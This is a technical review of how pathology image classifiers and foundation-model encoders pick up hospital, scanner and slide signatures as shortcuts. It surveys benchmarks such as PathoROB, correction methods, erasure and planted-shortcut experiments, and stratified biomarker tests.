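A balanced fold has 40 positives and 40 negatives. Pairing A with B, C with D and E with F balances every fold. Pairing A with E and B with F instead gives one fold with 55 positives and 15 negatives and another with 25 positives and 65 negatives, for an error of 1,700. With forty hospitals there are about 10¹⁹ possible assignments, so the team used optimisation software. The software balanced the folds as well as an ordinary split for 32 of the 58 features they tried to predict.

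When the training and test slides came from different hospitals, the AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under an ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable. In breast cancer, the AUC for the patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about chance level. The AUC for HER2 status did not differ, and those for ER, PR and lobular versus ductal cancer fell only slightly. The proportions of ER-, PR- and HER2-positive tumours also varied between hospitals, but the networks can predict these features from the tissue itself, so recognising the hospital added little.

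Of the sites that contributed breast slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. The networks mistook its patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry more often under an ordinary split than under a site-preserving split. This is consistent with the networks using the site as a shortcut to predict ancestry, though only three of the 20 patients tested had European ancestry.

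Domain shift may explain part of the drop in performance under a site-preserving split. The split can also hide a real link between tissue and outcome if the link exists at only one hospital. But a classifier meant for other hospitals still needs to perform well under this split.

### Hospital recognition without hospital labels

In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) tested two networks of the same design, neither trained to recognise hospitals. DenseNet was trained on everyday photographs, and KimiaNet was trained to distinguish TCGA's cancer types. The team computed embeddings for 8,579 slides from 141 institutions and trained a small neural classifier to predict the institution from them. For the 24 institutions with the most slides, the classifier was right 70% of the time with DenseNet's embeddings and 86% with KimiaNet's. The team kept patients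 with several slides out of the test set, so the classifier couldn't predict the institution by recognising a patient.

Of the 141 institutions, 57 had supplied only one type of cancer, so features that distinguish cancer types also help to identify the hospital. The team therefore repeated the test within each cancer type, and KimiaNet still led by 14 points on average. They concluded that KimiaNet had probably learned to recognise hospitals as an aid to classifying cancers. A probe can't establish that, because training on tissue may also lead a network to encode differences that its classifier doesn't use.

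The team found more direct evidence of harm in image search, which compares embeddings to help pathologists find similar past cases. They searched for the five closest matches to each of ten prostate slides from Pittsburgh, and 43 of the 50 results also came from Pittsburgh, against about 10 expected by chance. They later trained a network to match images only with images from other hospitals. Accuracy in recognising the hospital fell from 73% to 41% for lung slides and from 68% to 43% for brain slides.

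### Foundation models still record the hospital

Foundation models learn from far more slides and hospitals, but that doesn't necessarily make them ignore the site signature. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on two datasets. One contained lung cancer slides from five TCGA contributors, and the other, CAMELYON16, contained lymph node slides from women with breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht.

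When no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, a linear probe identified the hospital almost perfectly on the lymph nodes and with over 90% accuracy for most encoders on the lung slides. After Macenko or Reinhard normalisation, it still scored over 97% on the lymph nodes and over 80% on the lung slides for most encoders. Distance-based probes lost more accuracy, so normalisation seems to weaken mainly the most obvious part of the hospital signature. For UNI and Phikon, a nearest-neighbour probe was almost as accurate using only the ten directions of greatest variation as it was using the full embedding.

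The team then tested whether classifiers rely on information about the hospital. They trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue on four sets of 30,000 patches. Each set had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches and equal numbers from each hospital, but the link between hospital and diagnosis varied across the sets.

| Training set | Share of Radboud patches with tumour | Share of Utrecht patches with tumour |
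|---|---|---|
| No link | 50% | 50% |
| Weak link | 67% | 33% |
| Strong link | 83% | 17% |
| Complete link | 100% | 0% |

In the test set, normal patches came from Radboud and tumour patches from Utrecht, the reverse of the complete link in training. Accuracy was above 90% after training with no link between hospital and class, clearly lower with the strong link, and below chance with the complete link. It fell because the classifiers had learned to use the hospital to tell tumour from normal tissue. Stain normalisation helped in the more extreme cases, but accuracy after training with the complete link stayed below chance.

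This test is deliberately harsh. At a third hospital, the signature would be unfamiliar rather than reversed, so the shortcut might do less damage. The experiment also used only 14 slides from each hospital. Still, how easily the hospital could be recovered was a poor guide to the size of the damage. Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow generally made the hospital easier to recover than older ones did, but classifiers built on them were somewhat more accurate with the weak and strong links.

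De Jong and colleagues used a different method to trace errors back to the medical centre. When a nearest-neighbour classifier gave a patch the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres had supplied the neighbours with that wrong type. They did this for breast and colon cancer, which all five of their centres had supplied, so about 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre if the encoder's features did not depend on the centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own centre.

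This evidence is stronger than the probe accuracies from the same study. The dataset had ten patches from each slide, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them in one fold, so a probe might have identified the centre by recognising the slide. But a neighbour with a different cancer type must come from a different slide.

### The PathoROB benchmark

In June 2026, Kömen and colleagues published PathoROB, the benchmark built around the robustness index, in *Nature Communications*. They tested 20 encoders on its roughly 100,000 patches, which cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Linear probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

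According to Ebbert and Della Corte's summary of the 2025 version of the study, the encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the robustness index, which has a maximum of 1. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), but larger training sets usually go with larger networks and newer methods, so this doesn't establish that more data was the cause. Encoders trained on images together with text also did well.

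Aignostics, a Berlin company, already uses the benchmark to promote its own encoders, ranking them as the most robust in *Atlas 2* (2026). Its staff helped build the benchmark, so independent comparisons are more useful here.

The results on PathoROB's lymph node data are more extreme than the averages. The table shows Grisi and colleagues' results on 20,400 of these patches, from the same two Dutch hospitals. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour probes, and guessing would score 50%. A positive margin means that diagnosis affects the distances to an image's nearest neighbours more than hospital does.

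| Encoder | Diagnosis accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Median margin | Images with zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.375 | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
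| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

All the encoders separate tumour from normal tissue well, and all of them also reveal which hospital an image came from. They differ in whether diagnosis or hospital has more influence on the distance between images. With Virchow2, diagnosis has more influence. For a typical image, the nearest images with the other diagnosis from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far away as the nearest images with the same diagnosis from the other hospital. With Hibou-L, they are only about 0.4 times as far away, so hospital has more influence.

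### What the margin adds

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has more images with a zero or negative margin, and the worst tenth of its images average −0.20, compared with −0.11 for Virchow2. The worst tenth had a negative average for all 20 pathology encoders on all three PathoROB datasets that Grisi and colleagues tested. The encoders ranked similarly across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Midnight-12k was the main exception, ranking seventh on the lymph nodes and first on the other two.

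The team also tested whether the margin predicts shortcut learning. They trained linear classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between hospital and diagnosis and measured how much of its accuracy above chance each classifier lost. Encoders with higher median margins lost less. On the lymph node data, the rank correlation was 0.88 for hospitals that were also in the training data and 0.64 for new hospitals, where ordinary domain shift also lowers accuracy.

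The robustness index predicted these losses about as well. Grisi and colleagues haven't yet shown that the per-image scores help developers find the patients or tumour subtypes on which an encoder performs poorly. The margin also needs a label for the variable being tested, so it can't reveal an unknown shortcut.

### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain normalisation changes the image before the encoder processes it, while batch correction adjusts the embeddings afterwards. The PathoROB study tested both, separately and together. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the combination reduced but did not eliminate the loss of accuracy caused by the hospital.

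Stain normalisation can help a classifier even when the hospital can still be identified from the slides. In the TCGA study, 35.7% of features became undetectable under a site-preserving split without normalisation, compared with 17.5% with the Macenko method. Howard and colleagues suggest that weaker colour differences make a network more likely to learn from the biology. They recommend using both normalisation and site-preserving splits.

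Batch correction can damage the diagnosis when hospitals have different mixes of patients. The simplest form subtracts each hospital's average from its embeddings. Suppose that tumour raises one feature by t, that hospital h shifts it by c_h, and that a share p_h of the hospital's patches are tumour. If normal tissue without a shift has the value 0, the hospital's average is c_h + p_h t, and subtracting it gives

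tumour patch: (1 − p_h) t

normal patch: −p_h t

The correction removes the shift c_h, but the result depends on the share of tumour patches at each hospital. If the share is 90% at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, tumour patches from A end up at 0.1t, tumour patches from B at 0.9t, and normal patches from B at −0.1t. Tumour patches from A are then closer to normal patches from B than to tumour patches from B. With equal shares at both hospitals, the correction would work perfectly in this simple model.

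Results with ComBat, a more cautious correction, vary between datasets. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tests whole-slide classifiers after varying the link between hospital and diagnosis across five strengths in the training data, with no link in the test data. The table shows an overall robustness score out of 100 for classifiers built on CONCH with two methods of combining patches.

| Dataset | Method | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
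|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 lymph nodes | ABMIL | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMELYON16 lymph nodes | TransMIL | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| TCGA breast cancer | ABMIL | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| TCGA breast cancer | TransMIL | 90.5 | 86.1 |

ComBat improved scores on the lymph nodes but lowered them on the breast tumours. Averaged over four datasets, it changed CONCH's score by about one point or less with either method. The breast tumour classifiers already scored around 90 without it, so they may have had less hospital bias and more useful information for ComBat to remove.

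Retraining the encoder is a remedy that takes more computation. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that SPECTRA, which trains on matched scans and stains, raised the robustness index most on the lymph node data. But on PathoROB's TCGA data, the share of an image's neighbours with the same cancer type fell for every encoder.

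### Patients with more than one slide

Unlike BreakHis, TCGA has several slides for some patients, so a probe can train on one slide and be tested on another from the same patient. Traces found only on the training slide, such as a fold or the section's thickness, then don't help. The probe can only use what the patient's slides share, which includes the tumour's biology but often also the fixation, staining batch and scanner.

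In their July 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on CONCH, averaging its patch embeddings over each slide, and on TITAN, an encoder that produces one embedding for a whole slide. The probe identified the correct patient 14.0% of the time with CONCH and 20.3% with TITAN. Chance accuracy was about 0.3%, which implies about 320 patients.

Recognising the hospital could account for part of this. A probe that identified the hospital perfectly and then guessed among its patients would have an accuracy of 14% (45 hospitals divided by 320 patients). The similarity between slides suggests that the features also reflect the individual patient. The table shows the average cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance).

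| Pair of slides | CONCH | TITAN |
|---|---|---|
| Different sites | 0.664 | 0.233 |
| Same site, different patients | 0.847 | 0.739 |
| Same patient | 0.936 | 0.902 |

A patient's own slides are the most alike, but most of the increase in similarity already appears between different patients from the same site.

Each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, as Dehkharghanian and colleagues explain, so two slides with the same code also share a cancer type. This makes it harder to interpret the audit's hospital probe, which had an AUC of 0.955 with CONCH and 0.980 with TITAN. If a cancer makes up a tenth of the slides, a probe that recognised only the cancer type would have an AUC of about 0.95 for that cancer's site codes. The earlier TCGA studies avoided this problem by testing within one cancer type or by combining the codes of each institution.

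### Patients shared between training and test sets

The audit mainly covered vision-language models, which answer written questions about a slide. Developers often train these models on TCGA slides paired with text, then test them on question sets that also use TCGA slides. Zhang and colleagues used the slides' barcodes to check eight training sets for overlap with four test sets. The training set WSI-Bench included 92.3% of the patients in the test set SlideBench-VQA, 100% of those in WSI-VQA, and 83.1% of those in its own test set.

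Removing the shared patients doesn't remove the shared sites:

| Training set | Test set | Test patients also in training | Test sites also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA | 0% | 11.0% |

It is less clear how much the overlap raised scores. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench-VQA. In four groups of questions, its accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on patients in its training data than on other patients. But the groups are small, and all four gaps are smaller than their standard errors. The largest gap depends on 14 questions about patients outside the training data.

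Comparing published scores doesn't isolate the effect of patient leakage, because the models differ in too many other ways. On SlideBench-VQA, PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% although its training data included 94.3% of the test patients, while SlideChat, whose training data included none of them, scored 81.2%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend new test sets from hospitals that contributed to none of the major public training sets. Splitting TCGA again can't provide these, because those training sets already include data from nearly all of its sites.

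## When a recoverable variable changes the diagnosis

In all six cases, the acquisition variable left a measurable trace in the embeddings. Researchers have tested much less often whether this trace changed a diagnosis. The table applies the three questions about recovery, reliance and failure to each case, and also shows whether the variable predicted the label.

| Variable | Predicts the label? | Recovered? | Reliance tested? | What failed on new data |
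|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide, BreakHis | Completely | Yes, with shuffled diagnoses | Yes, the classifier learned meaningless labels slide by slide | Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 92.4% on new patients |
| Magnification, BreakHis | Hardly | Yes, 80% by a network trained for it | No | About a third of benign images called malignant at 40× and 200× |
| Magnification, foundation models | No | Visible in plots, no probe | No | Accuracy dipped between the training scales |
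| Slide, prostate biopsies | Partly | Yes, 81 to 90% | No | Gleason accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower across slides than within them |
| Scanner, breast cancer slides | Not in the test slides | Through distances, no probe | Yes, the same slide got different outputs | Labels changed with the scanner, while AUC mostly held |
| Hospital, TCGA and lymph nodes | Often | Yes, 88 to 98% in PathoROB | Yes, with planted links | AUC fell by 0.069 on average at unseen hospitals |

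Where the slide or hospital predicted the diagnosis, scores fell on test sets without that correlation. Magnification and scanner predicted the diagnosis weakly or not at all, and the failures involving them look like domain shift. For the prostate biopsies and for magnification, nobody has established whether the classifiers used the variable.

### An embedding with two numbers

A small example shows why a classifier can ignore a variable that a probe reads easily. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a disease part and an acquisition part:

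z = d u + a v + noise

Here d is +1 for a malignant image and −1 for a benign one, and a is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. The directions u and v are perpendicular. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 along u and 0.5 along v, so the hospital is easier to detect than the disease. A probe that uses only the v component identifies the hospital correctly 97.7% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the u component gets the diagnosis right 84.1% of the time.

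A linear diagnostic classifier computes a score from both numbers:

s = w_u z_u + w_v z_v

Moving a patient from hospital B to hospital A changes the score by 2w_v, so w_v measures how much the classifier relies on the hospital. The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on w_v, because the probe has its own weights.

Training sets w_v according to the link between hospital and diagnosis. Let ρ be the average of d × a over the training images, with equal numbers from each hospital and of each diagnosis. If the malignant share is the same at both hospitals, ρ is 0. If all malignant images come from A and all benign ones from B, ρ is 1. The average malignant and benign embeddings then differ by 2 along u and by 2ρ along v. A standard linear classifier (Fisher's discriminant) divides each difference by the variance that remains within a diagnosis. That is 1 along u and 1 − ρ² + 0.25 along v, which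 gives

w_v ÷ w_u = ρ ÷ (1.25 − ρ²)

| Link ρ | Malignant share at A and B | w_v ÷ w_u | Accuracy if the link persists | Accuracy without the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 75%, 25% | 0.50 | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| 0.8 | 90%, 10% | 1.31 | 91.6% | 68.5% |
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 4.00 | 98.7% | 53.9% |

The rows differ only in their training labels. They all use the same encoder, and the hospital is equally easy to recover from its features. The classifier in the last row has the best score on data like its training data but performs close to chance on other data.

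The ratio also depends on how clear the disease signal is. Halving the noise along u divides the ratio by four, so at ρ = 0.8 it drops from 1.31 to 0.33. This may be why classifiers built on newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more robust to planted hospital links, even though the hospital was easier to recover from those encoders' features.

In the example, a probe can also mislead in the other direction. Even if the acquisition part is removed from the embedding entirely, a probe can still identify the hospital 77% of the time in an audit on images with ρ = 0.8, by detecting malignancy and predicting the hospital that supplies most of the malignant images.

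A new hospital can cause errors even when ρ was 0 in training. As with a new scanner, adding a vector Δ to every embedding moves every score by w · Δ. A classifier trained at both A and B, with no link between hospital and diagnosis, has w_v = 0, so a shift along v doesn't change its scores. A classifier trained at A alone also has no link to learn, but it has no examples from which to learn that v is irrelevant. Suppose that the noise is equal in all directions and that v lies at 60° to u instead of perpendicular to it. The classifier trained at A puts its weight along u, so a move to hospital B shifts every score by half the distance between the average benign and malignant scores.

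### Erasing a direction

An obvious way to test reliance is to delete the variable from the embedding, retrain the classifier and measure the lost AUC. For a single direction v of length 1, the deletion is

z′ = z − (z · v) v

In the example with ρ = 0.8, deleting the variable's direction would lower accuracy from 91.6% to 84.1% on data with the link and raise it from 68.5% to 84.1% on data without it. But a drop on the original data may mean either that the classifier used the variable as a shortcut, or that the disease changes the image along the same direction and the deletion removed real evidence.

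Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, separates the two by matching. The variables were age and sex, and the images were retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both change the optic disc, so the problem is a real one there. The test pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age, retrains on the pairs, and erases again. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis among the pairs, so a shortcut should have nothing left to lose, while shared biology should still cost AUC. Removing any two directions can cost a little, so Sharma also erased directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and subtracted that cost:

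excess cost = cost of erasing the real directions − average cost of erasing the shuffled ones

Erasure lowered AUC in all 12 combinations of encoder and disease. The largest losses, 0.032 to 0.090, came from PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset whose healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients. Matching 79 pairs on age removed the loss for all three encoders. In four other combinations, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex as well, so auditors who had recorded only age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology.

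The test has a resolution of about 0.005 AUC, and it misses much of the shared biology. When Sharma deliberately added shared biology by shifting diseased patients' features along the age direction, erasure lowered AUC by 0.125 on all patients, but the excess after matching was only 0.007. The classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from other, correlated features. Finding no excess is therefore weaker evidence against shared biology than it appears.

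The amount of age information in an encoder's features did not predict how much performance fell when that information was erased. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 34% of the variation in age with DINOv2's features and 65% with those of RETFound, a retinal model, yet erasure lowered performance more for DINOv2 (0.090 against 0.057). Erasure was also incomplete. Linear probes fell to chance afterwards, but on the other retinal dataset a small neural network still separated patients over and under 60 with an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.722 before.

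Sharma did not control for site or device, but the same design applies to both. An auditor could pair each malignant patient with a benign one from the same hospital, then erase the hospital direction from the features. The design cannot be used for slide identity in BreakHis, because no slide contains both diagnoses.

### Planting a shortcut

Planting a shortcut avoids the problem of interpretation, because the experimenter knows what the link is and can remove it from the test set. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* does this for whole slides and measures the link between hospital and diagnosis with Cramér's V. When two diagnoses are equally common and two hospitals are equally represented, V equals the ρ of the example. The paper's robustness score is the balanced accuracy averaged over training sets with links from V = 0 to V = 1, so guessing would score 50.

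In telling ductal from lobular cancer on TCGA breast slides, the two encoders trained on images with text, CONCH and KEEP, scored between 85.7 and 90.5, while the four trained on images alone scored between 59.2 and 67.2. CONCH and KEEP also had the embeddings least dominated by the hospital, so on this task the hospital was more recoverable from the encoders that scored lower.

On lymph nodes, Kaiko's embeddings had the strongest hospital signal, but KEEP had the lowest score of the six encoders with the simpler of the two methods for combining patches (54.8, against 61.6 for Kaiko). The score also depends on how well an encoder finds metastases, and KEEP may simply be worse at that, whatever the link with hospital. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations of encoder, dataset and method.

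Pritha and colleagues accidentally introduced a shortcut in the liver MRI part of their audit. In 115 of 460 examinations, a program placed its crop outside the liver and set 189 of the 198 features to zero. On two of the three scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, compared with 200 of all 387 patients there. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis. A classifier trained on the first two scanners could therefore learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis, and its AUC on the third scanner was 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the training set included images from all three scanners, the AUC on the third was 0.726. After the team fixed the crop, the AUC on the third scanner was 0.519 with training on the first two scanners and 0.568 with training on all three.

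They then deliberately corrupted the repaired features in 24 different ways. They measured performance as the share of patient pairs at different disease stages that the model ranked in the right order. Performance never changed by more than 0.013 when every scanner was in the training data, but it fell by up to 0.090 when the corrupted scanner was held out. A developer who ran only the first kind of test would not have noticed the corruption.

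Planting a shortcut can also show whether an explanation method detects it. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, built a classifier whose score is an exact sum of contributions from a few axes, much as s above is the sum of a disease term and a hospital term. The planted shortcut ended up on one axis. Removing that axis raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. The study tested the method on images of skin, blood cells, bone marrow and chests, but not on tissue sections.

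If the link creates the reliance, weakening the link should reduce the reliance. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several remedies on chest X-rays, retinal scans and handwritten digits, and found that reliance depended on how strong the link was in training. One remedy was to oversample the rare combinations, which in the example means repeating malignant images from hospital B until ρ is near 0. The best models combined oversampling with a penalty that separates the variable's features from the diagnostic ones. Oversampling needs at least a few rare cases to repeat, so it cannot work at ρ = 1, where there are none.

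### Splitting the variance among concepts

The 77% probe in the example went wrong because it tested the hospital on its own. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much of the variance in a network layer each variable explains given all the others and the diagnosis. It assigns variance that two variables could both explain to the stronger contributor, and reports whatever is left unexplained.

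The team tested ICON on photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, pasting an image of a microscope lens into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma photographs, depending on the network. In the output layer, the share that ICON assigned to the lens rose from about 0 to 43% as the networks came to depend on it. They then audited the network trained without the lens, whose correct reliance on it is zero, using images in which the lens correlated with melanoma at 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe's score rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total over all variables.

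The early layers of this clean network encoded the lens, as expected for something visible in the image, but the later layers discarded it. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, the information remained through to the output. Probing an early layer would have given much the same result for both networks.

For a frozen pathology encoder with a simple classifier on top, the output score is the natural place to apply this idea, and it may not need a special method. In the team's simulations with known answers, ICON was clearly more accurate than its rivals inside the network. At the second-to-last layer, its error was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best alternative, where 0 is perfect. At the output score, an ordinary regression on all the variables together did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. A developer could therefore regress the malignancy score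 on diagnosis and hospital to estimate the hospital's share of the score. This works only if diagnosis and hospital vary separately. In BreakHis, the slide determines the diagnosis, so no regression can separate the effects of slide and diagnosis.

### Inserting tissue into a slide

Hernandez and colleagues tested what their classifiers rely on by changing the input and recording the output. The classifiers combine the embeddings of all the patches on a breast slide, so the researchers could add the patches of an annotated lesion from one patient to a benign slide from another. Adding eight regions of atypical ductal hyperplasia raised the average predicted probability of malignancy by 0.20 and that of atypia, the correct answer, by only 0.06.

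Inserting one atypical region from a slide that also had invasive cancer raised the probability of malignancy by 0.030 to 0.071, depending on the encoder. A region from a slide whose worst lesion was atypia raised it by only 0.005 to 0.009. The team suspected that the classifier had learned this difference from the labels, because BRACS labels each slide by its most severe lesion, so most atypical regions come from slides labelled as cancer. But the effect did not weaken when they removed the 75 malignant slides with annotated atypia from training. They think atypia next to cancer may look more like cancer. An inserted region also brings its own slide's stain and section thickness, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the lesion from that of its slide.

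They also ran the reverse test, comparing the effect of deleting the lesion that gave a slide its label with the effect of deleting the same number of random patches. Deleting the lesion lowered the output for carcinoma in situ but not for the atypical lesions, so the classifiers had been labelling atypical slides on other evidence. The attention maps, which show the patches that weigh most in the prediction, did not reveal this, because they ranked the lesion as highly on misclassified slides as on correctly classified ones.

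The same study has the clearest case of an acquisition shift in breast tissue. The BRACS slides came from Leica Aperio scanners, and the researchers applied the classifiers unchanged to 118 slides that a hospital in Granada had scanned on Philips machines. They had set a cutoff to catch at least 94% of lesions that were atypical or worse. Sensitivity held up on the Granada slides, but specificity fell from about 0.5 to between 0.00 and 0.07, so the classifiers correctly identified at most a few of the 50 benign slides.

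A classifier trained to tell the two sources apart did so perfectly (AUC 1.00), even on patches of fat, which carry no diagnostic information. The benign slides had shifted almost exactly along the direction that separates the sources (a cosine of 0.98), and the shift brought them closer to the lesions. As in the single-source case of the two-number example, training contained no link between hospital and diagnosis, but the new hospital's Δ still had a component along w.

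Erasing the direction and retraining raised specificity by only 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the four encoders. Specificity rose more for UNI2, but sensitivity dropped below 0.9. Even a new cutoff chosen from 100 local slides didn't restore the original performance.

### Scoring within strata

The simplest way to test whether a classifier relies on a variable is to score it only on patients who share the same value of that variable and see whether its performance drops. This does not require access to the embedding. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80% of grade 3 tumours and 20% of grade 1 tumours carry some mutation, and that a test set has equal numbers of each grade. A classifier that uses only grade would have an AUC of 0.80 for the mutation across the whole test set, but 0.5 within either grade.

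Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues applied this test to biomarker prediction in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. They used slides from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (*Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*, The Pathologist, 2026). Mutations and receptors often occur together or exclude each other, and many vary with tumour grade. The team trained several kinds of slide classifier, then measured how well they predicted each biomarker within groups defined by grade, by the number of mutations in the tumour, or by the status of another biomarker.

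According to the replies to referees in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the AUC for TP53 gene mutations in breast cancers was 0.84 over all patients and about 0.73 for classifiers trained and tested within single grades. For the oestrogen receptor, in an analysis limited to 717 White patients, the AUC was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in grade 1 tumours.

Grade alone came close to the trained classifiers on some tasks, at about 75% against just over 80%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. In colorectal cancer, predictions of BRAF gene mutations relied on microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that often accompanies them. The two call for different drugs, so a classifier that confuses them could lead to the wrong treatment.

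These confounders are biological. Grade is a property of the tumour and doesn't depend on the hospital or scanner, so the evidence doesn't bear directly on acquisition variables. A classifier that infers receptor status from grade is at least using a feature of the cancer, but it fails in the same way when the link between grade and the label changes. A classifier for TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours from TCGA and 0.36 on high-grade tumours from CPTAC, another public collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker association between grade and mutation in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because a cue that is constant within the high-grade group would give an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.36 suggests either a second variable whose link with the mutation is reversed in CPTAC, or chance variation from very few patients.

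A lower score within a stratum doesn't prove reliance either. Classifiers trained on one grade have fewer patients to learn from. Receptor-negative tumours are uncommon in grade 1, which makes the AUC there noisy. A real sign of the biomarker may also be fainter in tumours that look nearly normal.

The referees raised other objections. One asked whether the failures were specific to the models tested, since published models that predict several biomarkers at once had performed well. The same referee asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate guess at receptor status when a routine stain gives the answer. Another argued that differences between patient populations might explain the results better than biology, and that the study had not used its own findings to build a better model. The third called the paper excellent but found the statistics hard to follow and asked how accurate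 a model must be to matter.

Dawood and colleagues answered the first objection with new experiments on the whole-slide encoder TITAN, including a version that predicts all the biomarkers together, and found the same pattern. For TP53 in endometrial cancer, the joint model's AUC fell from 0.86 overall to 0.77 in high-grade tumours in TCGA, and from 0.74 to 0.60 in CPTAC. They answered the second objection with the analysis of White patients, though it covers only one source of difference between populations. They declined to build a new model, saying the paper was about evaluation. The editors accepted the revision after hearing back from only the third referee, so the file doesn't record whether the answers satisfied the other two.

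A related check compares the classifier with a model given only the suspect variables. Ndubuisi (2026), in *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, predicted the activity of four groups of genes in 284 TCGA breast cancer patients, once from UNI2 embeddings and once from measurements of scanner and image quality. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured activity in patients left out of training.

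| Gene group | UNI2 embedding | Scanner and image quality | Share of each tissue type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor | 0.487 | −0.056 | 0.207 |
| Cell division | 0.513 | 0.073 | 0.229 |
| Immune | 0.561 | −0.003 | 0.082 |
| Basal | 0.493 | 0.211 | 0.469 |

The scanner measurements did not predict the oestrogen receptor or immune genes, so a model could hardly have used them as a shortcut. They did carry some signal for the basal genes, which mark an aggressive subtype. The proportions of carcinoma, connective tissue and dead tissue on the slide predicted the basal genes about as well as the foundation model did. The hospital could still be a shortcut, because Howard and colleagues found that TCGA's hospitals differ in their share of receptor-positive patients, and measurements of scanner and image quality may not capture that difference.

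### Is an encoded hospital a hazard in itself?

Some researchers regard any strong acquisition signal in a foundation model as a defect. One encoder may serve hundreds of classifiers, whose training sets the encoder's developers will never inspect. Many of those sets will be small and come from two or three hospitals with different patients, which is enough to make w_v nonzero. De Jong and colleagues found the signal in all ten encoders they tested. Biology outweighed the medical centre on the original robustness index in only one encoder, which Ebbert and Della Corte identify as Virchow2, and only slightly.

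Repairs made after the encoder is trained have worked poorly. A small neural network could still predict age after erasure, ComBat lowered more scores than it raised, and the Granada cutoff still failed. Further training can also make the problem worse without an obvious change in performance. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, the AUC hardly changed, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On this view, the encoder is the right place for a fix, because every model built on it inherits the change.

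The opposing view is that an encoder should record nearly everything and leave the selection to the classifier. If the hospital and the diagnosis aren't linked in the training data, the classifier has no reason to use the hospital. Pritha and colleagues' lymph node results are the best evidence for this. The hospital could be recovered from Phikon's embeddings, yet tumour detection held up at new hospitals and got worse once the hospital signal was hidden. In the liver data, the team tried three changes to its network. An adversarial scanner classifier and random changes to image intensity were meant to reduce its dependence on the scanner, and the third change supplied extra MRI series. All three made the scanner harder to recover, but none improved the overall ranking of patients on new scanners. Across 13 sets of features, scanner recoverability didn't significantly predict performance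 on a new scanner (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.21), though 13 points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

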